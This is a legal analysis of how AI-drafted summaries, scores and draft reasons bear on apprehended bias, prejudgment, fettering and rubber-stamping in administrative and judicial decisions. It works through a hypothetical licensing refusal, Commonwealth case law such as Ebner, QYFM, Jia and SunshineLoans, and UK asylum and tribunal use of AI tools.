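# Apprehended Bias and Prejudgment in Decisions Made with AI Assistance

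## Machine-written drafts in official decisions and the rules of natural justice

Natural justice, also called procedural fairness, is the common-law duty to give a person a fair hearing and to decide without bias. Judges developed its rules for officials who relied on other people, such as a clerk or adviser who read the file first and wrote a memorandum. Officials and tribunals now also rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can generate a summary, a score, a recommended result or full draft reasons before a decision is made. This raises the question of whether relying on such a draft can make the decision unlawful. The question applies to any decision-maker, meaning the person or body that the law or an agreement names to decide, including arbitrators as well as civil servants.

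In a hypothetical case, a licensing officer must decide whether to renew a licence. The file contains complaints about the applicant, who has the right to answer them. Before the answer arrives, an AI system uses the file to generate a recommendation to refuse, with draft reasons. The answer arrives a few days later. The officer then approves the refusal, and the reasons go out over the officer's signature. What, if anything, is legally wrong?

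That depends on facts that the applicant cannot learn from the refusal letter. The officer may have read the answer, compared it with the complaints and concluded that the draft was right, which would give the officer a good defence to most legal challenges. Or the officer may have approved forty drafts that morning without ever opening the answer.

### The two rules and the role of the court

Natural justice consists of two rules. Under the hearing rule, a person whom a decision may harm must know the case against them and have a fair chance to answer it, and the decision-maker must consider the answer. Under the bias rule, the decision-maker must both be and appear impartial. Older judgments call these rules *audi alteram partem* (hear the other side) and *nemo judex in causa sua* (nobody should judge their own cause). What counts as a fair hearing depends on the statute and what the person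 stands to lose. An exchange of letters may be enough for a licence renewal but far too little for a deportation.

In the licensing example, the hearing rule was not met in substance if the applicant's answer arrived too late to affect the decision. The bias rule raises a separate concern that an outside observer might suspect prejudgment, since a written refusal already existed when the answer arrived.

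An applicant who wants to challenge a decision will usually seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public decision was lawfully made, not whether it was the best one. A party to a private arbitration challenges the award under arbitration legislation instead. An officer who listened carefully may still misjudge the applicant, and a refusal reached unfairly may still be right because the complaints justified it whatever the applicant wrote. Judges on judicial review do look at results to some degree, and Canadian judges routinely ask whether a decision was reasonable, but they do not simply substitute the decision they would have preferred. An applicant who proves unfairness normally wins a fresh decision, which may be another refusal. In England and Wales, Parliament requires courts to withhold a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the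 unfairness, except in cases of exceptional public interest.

The applicant also has to know that there is something to complain about, and in the licensing example the applicant sees only the officer's signature. In *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) examined automation in Australia after the controversy over Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. They considered the collection of data, the explanation given to the person affected, and review by a court. They argued that court review often depends on what happened at the earlier stages, including how transparent the system was.

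### Four kinds of assistance

"AI assistance" covers very different amounts of help. In April 2026, New Zealand's law-reform body, the Law Commission (2026), announced a review of government automated decision-making, which it defined as the use of digital technologies to *assist* decision-making processes. That definition covers both the licensing officer, who made the final choice personally, and an officer who had used AI only to put the complaints in date order. A court would hardly treat the two alike, so it is more useful to ask how much of the decision the system supplied.

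| Kind of assistance | What the licensing officer receives | What the officer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A short account of the complaints and the licence history | Find the facts, weigh them, choose a result and explain it |
| Risk score | A number or band, such as "high risk of further breaches" | Decide what the score means for this applicant, then all the rest |
| Recommendation | A proposed result: refuse | Decide whether to accept it, and on what grounds |
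| Draft reasons | Proposed findings and a justification for the result | Test the findings against the file, then adopt, change or discard the text |

A recommendation, with or without reasons, is a draft recommendation so long as it reaches the officer before the decision. The example has both.

The order in the table is only rough. Even a summary, which looks like the mildest help, can affect a decision, because an officer who reads nothing else cannot weigh a fact that it leaves out. A score can become a recommendation if managers tell staff to refuse everyone above a certain number. Draft reasons differ from the other kinds of help in their effect on later court proceedings. Reasons are ordinarily the best evidence that the decision-maker thought about the case, but they show less about the officer's thinking when a system wrote them.

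When AI contributes to a decision matters as well as how much it contributes. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, described two uses in a speech reported in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). In one, a judge writes a judgment in the ordinary way and an AI tool then suggests what to remove so that readers cannot identify the people involved. In the other, Birss uses AI to look for internal inconsistencies in his own draft judgments; he does not always agree with its suggestions, but has clarified wording as a result. In both, the judge had reached and written down a view before the AI contributed anything, whereas the licensing officer saw the AI's output first.

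### Three meanings of "bias"

Lawyers and computer scientists both worry about bias in AI-assisted decisions, and they are often talking about different things.

In law, bias is a lack of impartiality in the decision-maker. A closed or partial mind is hard to prove, so most cases concern apprehended bias, which is a reasonable appearance that the decision-maker might not be impartial, whether or not they are actually biased. The court judges that appearance from the viewpoint of the fair-minded observer, an imagined member of the public who is reasonably informed. An officer who owned a rival business would be an obvious case.

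Statistical bias is systematic error or group disparity in a model's outputs. The licensing system would have it if it generated refusals more often for applicants from one part of town than for others with the same complaints record. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for English judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), uses "bias" in this sense. Its section on bias covers the errors and biases that a model's output takes over from its training data, but not the bias rule. It refers judges to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, their handbook on fair treatment.

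Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. A tired officer who skims a fluent draft and approves it may be showing automation bias without having any stake in the outcome or hostility to the applicant.

Any one of the three can occur without the others. If the licensing system were free of statistical bias but the officer had resolved to follow it whatever the applicant wrote, the applicant would still have a complaint under the bias rule. Now suppose the system were badly skewed, but the officer, unaware of this, checked every line of the draft against the file with an open mind. The skew might well put the licensing authority in breach of equality law, but it would not by itself make the officer partial. It is harder to say whether automation bias can ever amount to apprehended bias, and much of the legal argument about AI drafts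 depends on the answer.

### Four complaints the applicant could make

The applicant's lawyer has four main lines of attack, and only one of them falls under the bias rule.

The complaint of apprehended bias would rest on prejudgment, which means reaching a conclusion too early and holding it so firmly that evidence and argument may not change it. The lawyer would argue that, because the refusal was written before the answer came, a fair-minded observer might think the officer's mind was already closed.

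Decision-makers fetter their discretion when they treat a policy, rule or recommendation as binding although the law requires a choice in each case. An office instruction never to depart from the AI system's recommendation would be strong evidence of fettering, even if the officer had read every page and had no fixed view of the applicant.

If the statute gives the decision to the licensing officer, the officer must make it. Letting someone or something else make it is unlawful delegation. Here the lawyer would say that the system had in substance refused the licence and the officer had merely signed the refusal.

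The last complaint is failure to consider the case, or rubber-stamping, which means formally approving a recommendation without considering the matter. This complaint would rest mainly on the unopened answer. It overlaps with the hearing rule, because a chance to reply is of little use if nobody reads the reply.

A single click on "approve" might support all four, but they need different proof. A lawyer arguing rubber-stamping wants to know what the officer read, while one arguing a fetter wants to know what the officer felt free to do. An officer may consider a case carefully but follow the recommendation because they mistakenly believe the rules leave no choice. That officer has fettered their discretion but has not rubber-stamped the recommendation.

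### How British officials and judges use these tools

The Home Office caseworkers who decide asylum claims are the closest British counterpart to the licensing officer. They have two tools built on the language model GPT-4o. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, and the other is a chat-style search of the department's policy on particular countries. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's briefing that draws on ministerial answers and freedom-of-information replies, the search tool reached all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool all caseworkers from April 2026. (Canadian visa officers have a processing aid of their own, a spreadsheet tool called Chinook.)

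In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete and had to be removed from the trial, although summarising is, on paper, the lightest kind of help. Between April and July 2026, with the tool in general use, Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. A caseworker who depends on a summary that omits part of a claim has not considered that part. The group wants the tools suspended and selects facts that support its case, but the pilot figure comes from the department's published evaluation.

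The Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when an AI tool has summarised their interviews. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* reports that counsel instructed by the group thought this "likely to be unlawful" as a matter of procedural fairness. The opinion is not binding, but its argument fits the hearing rule, since claimants cannot correct a summary they do not know exists. That would be true even if every caseworker were impartial.

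A claimant whom the Home Office refuses can appeal to the immigration tribunals, where the judge may also use AI. The tribunals have trained judges on a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, and judges have official approval to use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, the training materials allow judges to use the tool to produce a case outline, an index of the evidence, a timeline and a summary of each side's bundle of documents. They may have it list the issues in dispute and put that list into a decision template. After writing a decision, they may use it to check for omissions against summaries of the evidence and submissions. They may not use it for analysis, and they alone are responsible for the judgment. The tribunals are using AI under pressure from a backlog of 104,400 asylum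 appeals, nearly double the figure a year before, and a two-week deadline for delivering a decision after a hearing.

Officials and judges have described the tool differently. HM Courts and Tribunals Service told the newspaper that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and contributes nothing to the analysis or balancing of evidence. Lord Justice Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, explained in a training video how judges could generate summaries of findings on matters such as background, witness statements and arguments, so that this work is done before the hearing. His annual report, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Senior President of Tribunals' Annual Report 2025* (2026), had mentioned a narrower aim, transcribing hearings to speed up written reasons. The word "findings" leaves it unclear whether the tool does clerical work by recording findings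 the judge has made, or proposes findings before the hearing and so gives the judge something close to draft reasons. Even a list of disputed issues has some influence on the decision, because a judge working through a template may not think to ask about an issue left off the list.

Christopher McNall, a tax judge in the First-tier Tribunal, made narrow use of AI when ruling on whether the tax authority had to disclose material. He used it to summarise documents and said so in the decision. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, had done no legal research with AI, and called the judgement applied "entirely mine". Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, identified him as the first judge in England and Wales to confirm using Copilot in a reported decision. Other judges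 need not disclose such use, because the 2025 guidance imposes no general duty to describe preparatory work, but it does require them always to read the underlying documents.

In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary restated its policy, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that AI is to support judicial decision-making and not replace it. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person has to review or approve the output before it takes effect. The licensing office also had a human in the loop, the officer who clicked "approve". Judges and lawyers have voiced concern about over-reliance on AI, but Sargeant, who mapped 45 AI tools in use or development in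 British justice, found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether this kind of oversight is effective.

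## The test for apprehended bias

Courts word the fair-minded observer's question slightly differently from country to country, and Australian judges have also broken it into steps.

### *Ebner* and the three steps

In the leading Australian case, *Ebner v The Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000), the High Court considered two judges who had links to shares in ANZ, a large bank. Justice Goldberg was a beneficiary of a family trust that held 8,000 to 9,000 shares, and the bank was helping to fund the case before him. Justice Mandie inherited 2,400 shares after hearing an 18-day trial to which the bank was a party. He then gave judgment for the bank without disclosing the shares, and its opponents found out later. The High Court disqualified neither judge because their decisions could not realistically have changed the value of the shares.

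A judge must not hear a case if the fair-minded observer "might reasonably apprehend that the judge might not bring an impartial mind" to deciding it. Lawyers call this the "double might" because it requires only that the observer might reasonably fear partiality and that the partiality might occur. The possibility must be real and not remote, but it need not be likely. The court does not try to find out what the judge was actually thinking, so an officer's sincere evidence that an AI draft made no difference would not settle the question.

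The test for apprehended bias has three steps. The party alleging bias must first name the factor that might lead the decision-maker to decide on something other than the legal and factual merits. They must then explain how that factor could have that effect, which is called the logical connection. Finally, the court judges whether the observer's fear would be reasonable. The judges in *Ebner* described only the first two as steps and assessed reasonableness afterwards. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gageler counted three steps in the High Court of Australia's *QYFM v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), and the lead judgment in the same court's *SunshineLoans Pty Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2026) also has three.

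*QYFM* shows how much the outcome can depend on the middle step. A man from Burkina Faso lost his visa because of a drug conviction. One of the three judges who heard his visa appeal had earlier been the Commonwealth's Director of Public Prosecutions and had personally opposed his appeal against the conviction in court. Kiefel and Gageler found no logical connection between merely having held the office of Director and deciding the visa case unfairly. They did find a connection in having argued against this man in person, because a former opponent might have formed an unfavourable attitude to him and kept it. That was enough to establish apprehended bias, even though the earlier appeal had concerned only a question of law.

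The court set the visa ruling aside even though all three judges had agreed on the result. Once one judge appeared biased, it did not matter whether the other two would have reached the same result without him. The bias rule is therefore attractive to a party complaining about an AI draft, because the party does not have to prove that the draft changed the outcome.

### The English and Canadian wording

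English courts take their test from the House of Lords' decision in *Porter v Magill* (2001). According to Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*, an auditor investigating discounted sales of council houses that had cost the City of Westminster £31 million concluded that Porter should repay the money. Porter objected that the auditor had given a press conference while still investigating. Lord Hope framed the issue as whether a fair-minded and informed observer, knowing the facts, "would conclude that there was a real possibility" of bias. The Law Lords decided that this observer would not reach that conclusion.

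The Canadian wording comes from *Committee for Justice and Liberty v National Energy Board*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1976. The Board's chairman had earlier taken an active part in decisions on the subject that later came before the Board, though he had no money at stake. The majority disqualified him. Justice de Grandpré dissented, but later courts have adopted his formula. He asked whether an informed person who looked at the matter "realistically and practically" and thought it through would consider an unfair decision "more likely than not". The Ontario Court of Appeal, in a ruling excerpted in *Reasonable Apprehension of Bias* (2017), added that the informed person does not have a "very sensitive or scrupulous conscience". The same court, in a criminal case excerpted in *Apprehension of bias* (2016), required serious grounds because Canadian law strongly presumes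 that judges are impartial.

New Zealand's Supreme Court adopted the Australian wording in *Saxmere v Wool Board Disestablishment Company* (2009).

Most cases would come out the same way under any of these formulas, but the wording could matter in a close one. Suppose the office's records show that the licensing officer opened the applicant's answer for ninety seconds before approving the refusal. An Australian court could find that the observer might fear a closed mind, which would satisfy the test. In England the observer would have to reach a conclusion, though only that bias was a real possibility. A Canadian court that took "more likely than not" literally would need the observer to think unfairness probable, and the ninety seconds may not be enough to support that conclusion.

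Higgins and Levy, in *What the Fair Minded Observer Really Thinks About Judicial Impartiality*, regard the Australian test as easier to meet than the English one, though they find the two bodies of law largely alike. One difference, unrelated to degrees of probability, is that English law automatically disqualifies a judge who has a direct interest in the case, unless the interest is trivial. Australia's High Court rejected automatic disqualification in *Ebner* and applies the same steps to financial interests as to any other alleged source of bias.

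### A tool with nothing to gain

Apprehended bias usually arises from one of four sources, which Justice Deane listed in *Webb v The Queen* (1994). *Interest* covers cases such as the officer owning a rival business. *Conduct* includes what the decision-maker says and does, such as insulting the applicant at a meeting. *Association* means a relationship with someone involved, such as a brother who made one of the complaints. *Extraneous information* is prejudicial knowledge from outside the proper evidence, such as a rumour about the applicant heard at a party.

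The statute names the officer as decision-maker, so the court has to consider the officer's impartiality. A licensing authority might answer a bias complaint by pointing out that its AI system owns no business, has no relatives and gains nothing from a refusal. These facts defeat any argument that treats the software as a biased judge, but they do not show that the officer was impartial. An officer can also lose impartiality for reasons other than interest. The High Court of Australia called Deane's list a convenient frame of reference and left room for "some other circumstance".

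An AI draft could fall under several of these categories. If the system drew on an old police report that was not in the licensing file, and the officer read about it in the draft, the complaint would be about extraneous information. If the officer told colleagues that there was no point in reading answers because the drafts were always right, the complaint would be about conduct. A complaint only that a refusal was issued too early does not fit neatly into any of the four categories and would have to count as some other circumstance.

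The authority's answer still has some force at the second step. When a judge stands to make money, it is easy to see how the money might affect the decision. A draft gives the decision-maker no such motive, so the applicant's lawyer has to explain how else it could lead to an unfair result. The obvious candidate is a tendency to accept a ready-made answer, for which experiments on automation bias may be evidence.

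In *Technology and the Courts*, a submission to an Australian inquiry into judicial impartiality, Zalnieriute (2021) attributes the danger to secrecy instead. She argues that judges who rely on a commercial risk score cannot examine how the company's software produced it, and that this is incompatible with impartiality and independence. The point about independence is strong, since a judge who cannot test a score partly depends on whoever built it. But the argument is incomplete as a case for apprehended bias, because a judge may fail to understand a score and still give it little weight. A party would also have to show why this judge might follow the score against the merits.

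### What the observer knows

The answer to a bias complaint often depends on how much the court assumes the observer knows. The observer is a layperson, without detailed knowledge of the law or of a particular judge's character. In *QYFM*, Kiefel and Gageler placed the observer in a "contemporary setting" and said that courts cannot assume the uncritical attitudes of the past. Their observer is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious and can appreciate how things look to the person affected. The observer also understands human frailty, including the chance that information which a professional has consciously put aside may still have a subconscious effect. (The last point comes from *CNY17*, a 2019 case about prejudicial material in a file.)

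Courts have sometimes credited the observer with more knowledge than an ordinary person has. Higgins and Levy collected examples in which judges assumed the observer knew the law of passing off, the rules on security for costs and the "independent spirit" of the Scottish bar. Lakin (2025), in *Making Moral Sense of the Law on Bias*, describes an open disagreement about how much the observer should know in *Belize Bank*, a 2011 appeal to the Privy Council, the final court for some Commonwealth countries. An appeal board had to rule on an order for the bank to pay US$10 million to the government. The bank objected to two board members appointed by a prime minister who had favoured a particular use for the money. Lord Kerr, for the majority, thought the observer would know the structure of the appeal system, the small pool of candidates, the oath of office and that the two members could not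 outvote the chairman. Lord Brown, dissenting, wanted an observer closer to the person in the street, who knows none of this.

Neither *Ebner* nor *QYFM* involved AI, so what the observer knows about language models has to be worked out from these general principles. A contemporary layperson presumably knows that chatbots write fluent text and sometimes get facts wrong, but probably does not know that a language model can generate equally plausible reasons for refusing a licence or renewing it, depending on the prompt. This matters a good deal because it makes a persuasive draft refusal weak evidence that refusal was right. A party who wants the observer to be taken to know this would be wise to put it in evidence.

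The observer must also know the facts of the case, and the disagreement in *Belize Bank* would arise again here. An observer like Lord Kerr's would consider the office manual, the staff training and the rule that officers may reject any draft. One like Lord Brown's would mostly notice that the refusal existed before the answer did. The second view seems closer to the reasoning in *QYFM*, though an observer who knew nothing about how the office worked would not be informed.

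Zalnieriute recounts an Australian migration case, *ALA15* (2016), in which a party relied on statistics about a judge's past decisions. The Full Federal Court said that the observer could not assess the raw numbers without an analysis of the individual judgments behind them. By the same reasoning, a log showing that an officer accepted 98% of drafts would prove little until someone had checked how many of the drafts were sound.

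New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008) reports from the *Helow* case that an English court may also consider a judge's own statement of what he knew at the time. The court need not take the statement at face value, but nobody may cross-examine the judge about it.

### Whose view is it?

Critics say that the observer's view is really just the judge's own. Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, calls the observer a fiction, and critics can cite *QYFM* in support. QLS Proctor's *courts and judges bias* (2023) records that, applying the same test, five High Court judges thought the observer might reasonably fear bias in the former prosecutor, while Justices Steward and Gleeson thought it very unlikely that his part in the conviction appeal would, on its own, trouble the observer.

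In February 2019, Higgins and Levy surveyed 1,036 Australians and 1,028 UK residents about situations in which a judge might be biased. Respondents wanted disqualification much more often than the courts order it, especially where the judge had a financial interest or an ideological commitment. They were more divided about prejudgment. One scenario came from a case in which the High Court had disqualified a judge, by three votes to two, for earlier findings against a party. Most respondents would have let the judge sit. Higgins and Levy accept that an online survey is a crude way to find out what an *informed* person thinks, and extra information did make some results much closer. The survey still makes it hard to maintain that the observer holds the views of the actual public.

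Defenders of the test usually concede part of the criticism. Chief Justice French of Australia admitted that the decision is the court's own, but thought the observer useful for reminding judges to see the facts as people who are not judges would. Kiefel and Gageler called the observer a "deliberate and necessary construct" that ties the analysis to public confidence. This is a fair defence of the test as a discipline for judges, who may need it most when AI is involved. A judge who uses Copilot every week to summarise bundles may see nothing unusual in a machine-written draft that could trouble the person who has lost their licence.

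Lakin would abandon public perception as the basis of the test. He argues that English judges who claim to consult the observer are often judging actual unfairness, and that they should do so openly and consistently. On that approach, the appearance created by an early draft would help our applicant little, and the applicant would need evidence that the draft had led to unfair treatment. Higgins and Levy, in *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making*, want a different change. They complain that the present test takes no account of psychological research on cognitive bias, which a challenge to an AI draft would need.

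### Judges, officials and ministers

Two of the three formulas come from cases about non-judges, an auditor and an energy regulator, but courts apply the same words less strictly to officials. Administrative Law Matters' *The Problem with the Modern Law of Bias* explains the difference historically. Courts first developed strict rules for bodies that acted like judges, then extended them to an administrative state that could not have functioned under them. Tribunal members often sit because they already know the field. A regulator may write a rule, investigate a breach of it and impose the penalty, and is expected to talk to the industry while doing so. Ministers are even less like judges, since voters expect them to have policies and announce them.

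The High Court made a similar point in *Ebner* when it noted that few administrators have a judge's independence or security of tenure. It added that natural justice cannot stop a body from doing what its statute requires, which lawyers call the rule of necessity. A licensing authority that had built the AI system into every officer's workflow would have little success relying on that rule, because it helps when nobody else can lawfully decide, and here an officer could decide without the AI draft.

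The looser standard does help the authority in another way. Officials have always received memoranda and proposed results from their staff, and an observer who knows this will not be shocked that a draft exists. But while the standard allows an official to start with opinions, it does not allow one to stop listening or to act as both accuser and judge. In *Isbester v Knox City Council*, a 2015 case that the judges discussed in *QYFM*, the High Court found apprehended bias where a council officer had brought charges that led to a conviction and then took part in deciding what should follow from it.

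### The licensing refusal, step by step

The applicant's lawyer should name a more specific factor than "the use of AI", namely that the officer had a complete refusal with reasons, ready to approve, before the applicant had answered. "The use of AI" has the same weakness as the bare complaint that a judge has a mortgage with the bank in the case. In *Ebner*, the High Court gave such a mortgage as an example of something that will often have no logical connection with the merits.

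To establish the logical connection, the lawyer could argue that an officer who starts from a finished refusal might read the answer only to see whether it forces a change, or might read it without any care. Either would depart from deciding on the merits, because the applicant would have to overturn a result that nobody had properly reached. This argument is coherent, and a court would probably go on to the last step of the test.

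Whether the fear is reasonable then depends on what else happened. If the officer wrote a note on the answer, corrected two of the draft's findings and explained why the complaints still justified refusal, the observer would have little to fear. If the officer approved forty drafts that morning without opening the answer, the fear looks much more reasonable, but it would then be simpler to complain that the officer rubber-stamped the draft. The bias argument would be strongest if the officer had told the applicant by telephone that the decision was made and only the paperwork remained, because the early draft would support what the officer's own words already suggested. The timing of the draft alone would probably not be enough to establish apprehended bias against an official.

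### Waiver by a party who did not know

A good bias complaint can fail because the party waited too long to make it. In *Ebner* the High Court made its principle subject to waiver, so a party who knows of the problem and carries on without objecting may lose the right to complain. Otherwise people could hold back an objection and raise it only if they lost. In Canada, the Federal Court of Appeal held in *Energy Probe v. Atomic Energy Control Board* (1984), a challenge to a nuclear licensing decision, that it was too late to allege a reasonable apprehension of bias on appeal when nobody had raised it at trial. Canadian courts do not apply this rule automatically. Mondaq's *apprehending reasonable apprehension of bias* describes an appeal about a school board's liability for sexual assault in which counsel's failure to object at the start of the trial did not defeat the claim.

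The English Court of Appeal said in *Locabail* (2000) that a waiver must be clear and that the party must know all the relevant facts. Justice Mandie's shares came to light only after judgment, and the courts considered the objection on its merits. The High Court did the same in *Charisteas*, a family case that AUSPUBLAW's *Without Fear or Favour* (2022) recounts. The trial judge had met one side's barrister for coffee and exchanged text messages with her while the case was running. The other side learned of this after judgment, and the High Court unanimously found a reasonable apprehension of bias.

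An applicant who sees only an officer's signature has therefore not waived any objection to the use of AI by staying silent. The position is less clear where the authority's website says in general terms that staff "may use AI tools". A person who has read that sentence does not know that a draft refusal was on the officer's screen before their answer arrived, and it would be harsh to treat their silence as consent. In *QYFM*, the former prosecutor had his associate email the parties about his earlier role minutes before the hearing, and counsel objected as soon as it began. If an authority similarly wrote to applicants about the draft refusal and invited them to object, it would get more objections at the outset, but it could treat anyone who stayed silent as having waived theirs.

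## The difference between prejudgment and a provisional view

An officer who has read a file full of complaints will usually lean towards refusal before the applicant's answer arrives. This is lawful, because hardly anyone can read a file without forming some impression. It becomes unlawful prejudgment only if the officer is so attached to that impression that the answer cannot change it.

### A mind open to persuasion

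The standard definition of prejudgment comes from the High Court of Australia's 2001 decision in *Minister for Immigration v Jia Legeng*. Jia had been sentenced to more than six years in prison for crimes that included a sexual offence against his former partner, but a tribunal had ruled in his favour on his right to stay. In April 1997 the immigration minister said on the radio that he did not believe people who had committed significant crimes were of good character. Eight weeks later he cancelled Jia's visa on the ground that Jia was not of good character. A majority of the Full Federal Court inferred that the minister's mind had been closed, but the High Court reversed its decision.

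The High Court defines prejudgment as a state of mind "so committed to a conclusion already formed as to be incapable of alteration". The decision-maker's mind need not be blank, as long as it is open to persuasion. This definition applies to actual bias; apprehended bias requires only that the observer might reasonably fear such a state of mind.

Justice Hayne identified four parts of a complaint of prejudgment. The complaint alleges that the decision-maker has an opinion on something in issue, will apply it, and will do so without considering the facts and arguments afresh. It also assumes that the law requires fresh consideration of that question in each case. Hayne observed that such complaints often fail because a person with a firm opinion may still listen.

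In the licensing example, it is hard to show that the officer holds an opinion at all. The draft contains one, but it becomes the officer's only if the officer adopts it. The need for fresh consideration is easier to establish, because the applicant has a right to answer the complaints and the officer must then decide whether they are true. By contrast, Hayne thought the minister could settle a general standard in advance, by deciding and announcing what "not of good character" meant, provided that the statute could bear that meaning. A licensing authority with similar latitude could decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and include that definition in the AI system's instructions.

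The minister, like the licensing officer, worked from a document that someone else had prepared. In a companion case about a man named White, the department prepared a minute that set out his convictions alongside his voluntary work and his claim to have stopped drinking. The department advised the minister that he *could* find bad character and asked him to mark his decision on each question. He decided every question against White. The High Court counted the minute in the minister's favour because nothing in it treated a conviction as conclusive. An AI draft that gave the case for renewal as well as the case for refusal would help an authority in the same way, and much more than a draft that gave only the case for refusal.

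Jia also lost on apprehended bias, largely because the decision-maker was a minister. The minister had to give the case genuine consideration with an open mind, but did not have to avoid every appearance of bias that would disqualify a judge. Justice Kirby dissented in Jia's case because the minister had commented on the case and decided it soon afterwards. Kirby decided against White, whom the minister had not mentioned in public and whose visa the minister cancelled a year and a half after the interview. An AI draft concerns one applicant and may be only days old when the officer decides, so Kirby's reasoning would partly favour the applicant. But Kirby was concerned about the minister's own remarks, whereas the officer did not write the draft.

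### Councillors, regulators and rule-makers

English judges call a permitted leaning *predisposition* and a closed mind *predetermination*. In *R (Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland* (2008), an opponent of a leisure centre development challenged a planning permission that the council's ruling group had voted through shortly before an election. The Court of Appeal upheld the permission. Greaves, in *Abiding by the rules*, says the test is whether a fair-minded observer would conclude that there was a real risk of closed minds. Councillors may publicly support a project and then vote for it, provided they still consider the planning arguments when they decide.

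Proof that an officer read all the papers, including the applicant's answer, is not a complete defence to a complaint of prejudgment. The judge in *Bovis Homes Ltd v New Forest District Council* (2002) explained that predetermination is wrong even if every relevant consideration has "passed through the predetermined mind", because a person who has already decided the result does not properly weigh one consideration against another.

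Parliament gave councillors in England and Wales further protection in section 25 of the Localism Act 2011. A court must not find that a councillor had, or appeared to have, a closed mind "just because" the councillor had earlier done something that indicated their view, but it can still rely on other evidence. The section covers elected and co-opted members but not council employees, so the licensing officer could not rely on it. It may not help a councillor who receives an AI draft either, because it concerns what the decision-maker did earlier, and the council's software produced the draft.

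Two decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada show how the standard can change with the type of decision and the stage it has reached. In *Old St Boniface Residents Association v Winnipeg* (1990), a councillor had spoken for a developer at a private committee meeting and later sat on the committee that considered the rezoning. The court did not disqualify him, holding that objectors had to show he had prejudged the matter so far that any argument against his view would be futile.

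*Newfoundland Telephone* (1992) concerned a utilities board examining a telephone company's costs. One of its commissioners, a consumer advocate, attacked the company's executives in the press as "fat cats". The court would have tolerated strong remarks while the board was only investigating, unless they revealed a closed mind. But the commissioner kept making them after the board called a hearing, when the stricter test of reasonable apprehension of bias applied. The court held the board's order void.

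Refusing to renew one person's licence is more like the telephone company's hearing than like a vote on rezoning. An office that ran its AI system while still collecting complaints could describe the output as part of its investigation. That description would be much less convincing if the office ran the system after inviting the applicant to answer.

American courts are especially lenient with agencies when they make general rules. In *Association of National Advertisers v Federal Trade Commission* (1979), a federal appeals court allowed the Commission's chairman to take part in rulemaking on children's television advertising, which he had publicly criticised. To disqualify him, his opponents needed clear and convincing evidence that he had an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. The same court had been stricter in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools* (1970),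 where the Commission was judging a particular business. It asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that the agency had to some extent decided the case before hearing it. This stricter test would apply to the licensing refusal.

### Harsh findings in *SunshineLoans*

In *SunshineLoans* (2026), a judge had reached very firm conclusions about a company and its witnesses but had not prejudged what remained to be decided. The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued the company, a lender, over a fee it charged customers who rescheduled their repayments. The law permitted a fee for defaulting but not for amending the contract. Justice Derrington planned one hearing on whether the lender had broken the law and, if necessary, a second on the penalty, as Australian courts commonly do in such cases.

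After the first hearing, the judge found that the lender had broken the law in 670,609 loan contracts. The lender's witnesses had insisted that customers were in default even when the lender had agreed to new payment dates. A director, Mr Powe, had testified that varying a contract was not changing it. The judge called Powe's evidence "preposterous", compared him to someone schooled to advance a theory, and found that he had not tried to give his evidence honestly.

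ASIC then asked for penalties of $10.5 million, and the lender asked the judge to step down. The lender argued broadly that his language showed hostility to the company, but he rejected that argument. It also argued, more narrowly, that he could not fairly assess Powe a second time. He accepted this and withdrew once he learned that Powe would testify again and that ASIC would again attack Powe's credibility.

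ASIC appealed, and the Full Federal Court voted two to one to send the case back to Derrington. Justice Perram, dissenting, thought a judge who splits a trial should show restraint in the first judgment where possible, and that an observer might well doubt Derrington's impartiality about Powe. In March 2026 all seven judges of the High Court of Australia agreed with the majority.

Their reasons differed. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Gleeson thought the claim failed at the second step of the test for apprehended bias, because there was no logical connection between the harsh findings and an unfair penalty. Whoever set the penalty was legally expected to use those findings, so an observer could not object if the judge did so. Justice Jagot relied on the first judgment being final. Its findings would bind any judge who set the penalty, so she thought that judge's mind should be firmly closed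 about the breaches and open about the penalty.

Justice Gordon added that nobody yet knew which parts of Powe's new evidence ASIC would dispute. Justice Beech-Jones accepted that harsh words about a witness might, in principle, lead a judge to treat the witness's later evidence unfairly, but thought that fear unreasonable here. Justice Edelman said that reasonable minds might differ about the case. He thought there might have been apprehended bias if the judge had said or implied that he would disregard Powe's evidence on penalty, whatever that evidence was. Justice Steward agreed with Gageler and Gleeson, Gordon and Edelman, and noted that a judge in this position may still hand over the penalty hearing as a matter of good case management.

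The lender also argued that the judge might be "cognitively anchored" to his first opinion of Powe. Jagot replied that the argument did not apply because the law required the judge to start from his earlier findings. She did not have to decide how strongly a first opinion influences judges in general.

### Why a draft written before the answer is different

In *SunshineLoans*, the judge made his findings after the lender had called its witnesses and argued its case over six days of hearings. The AI system generates the draft refusal before the applicant has been heard. This difference matters because a licensing authority might cite the case to show that a firm view formed in the ordinary course of work is not prejudgment. The draft does not bind the officer, who still has to decide whether the complaints are true.

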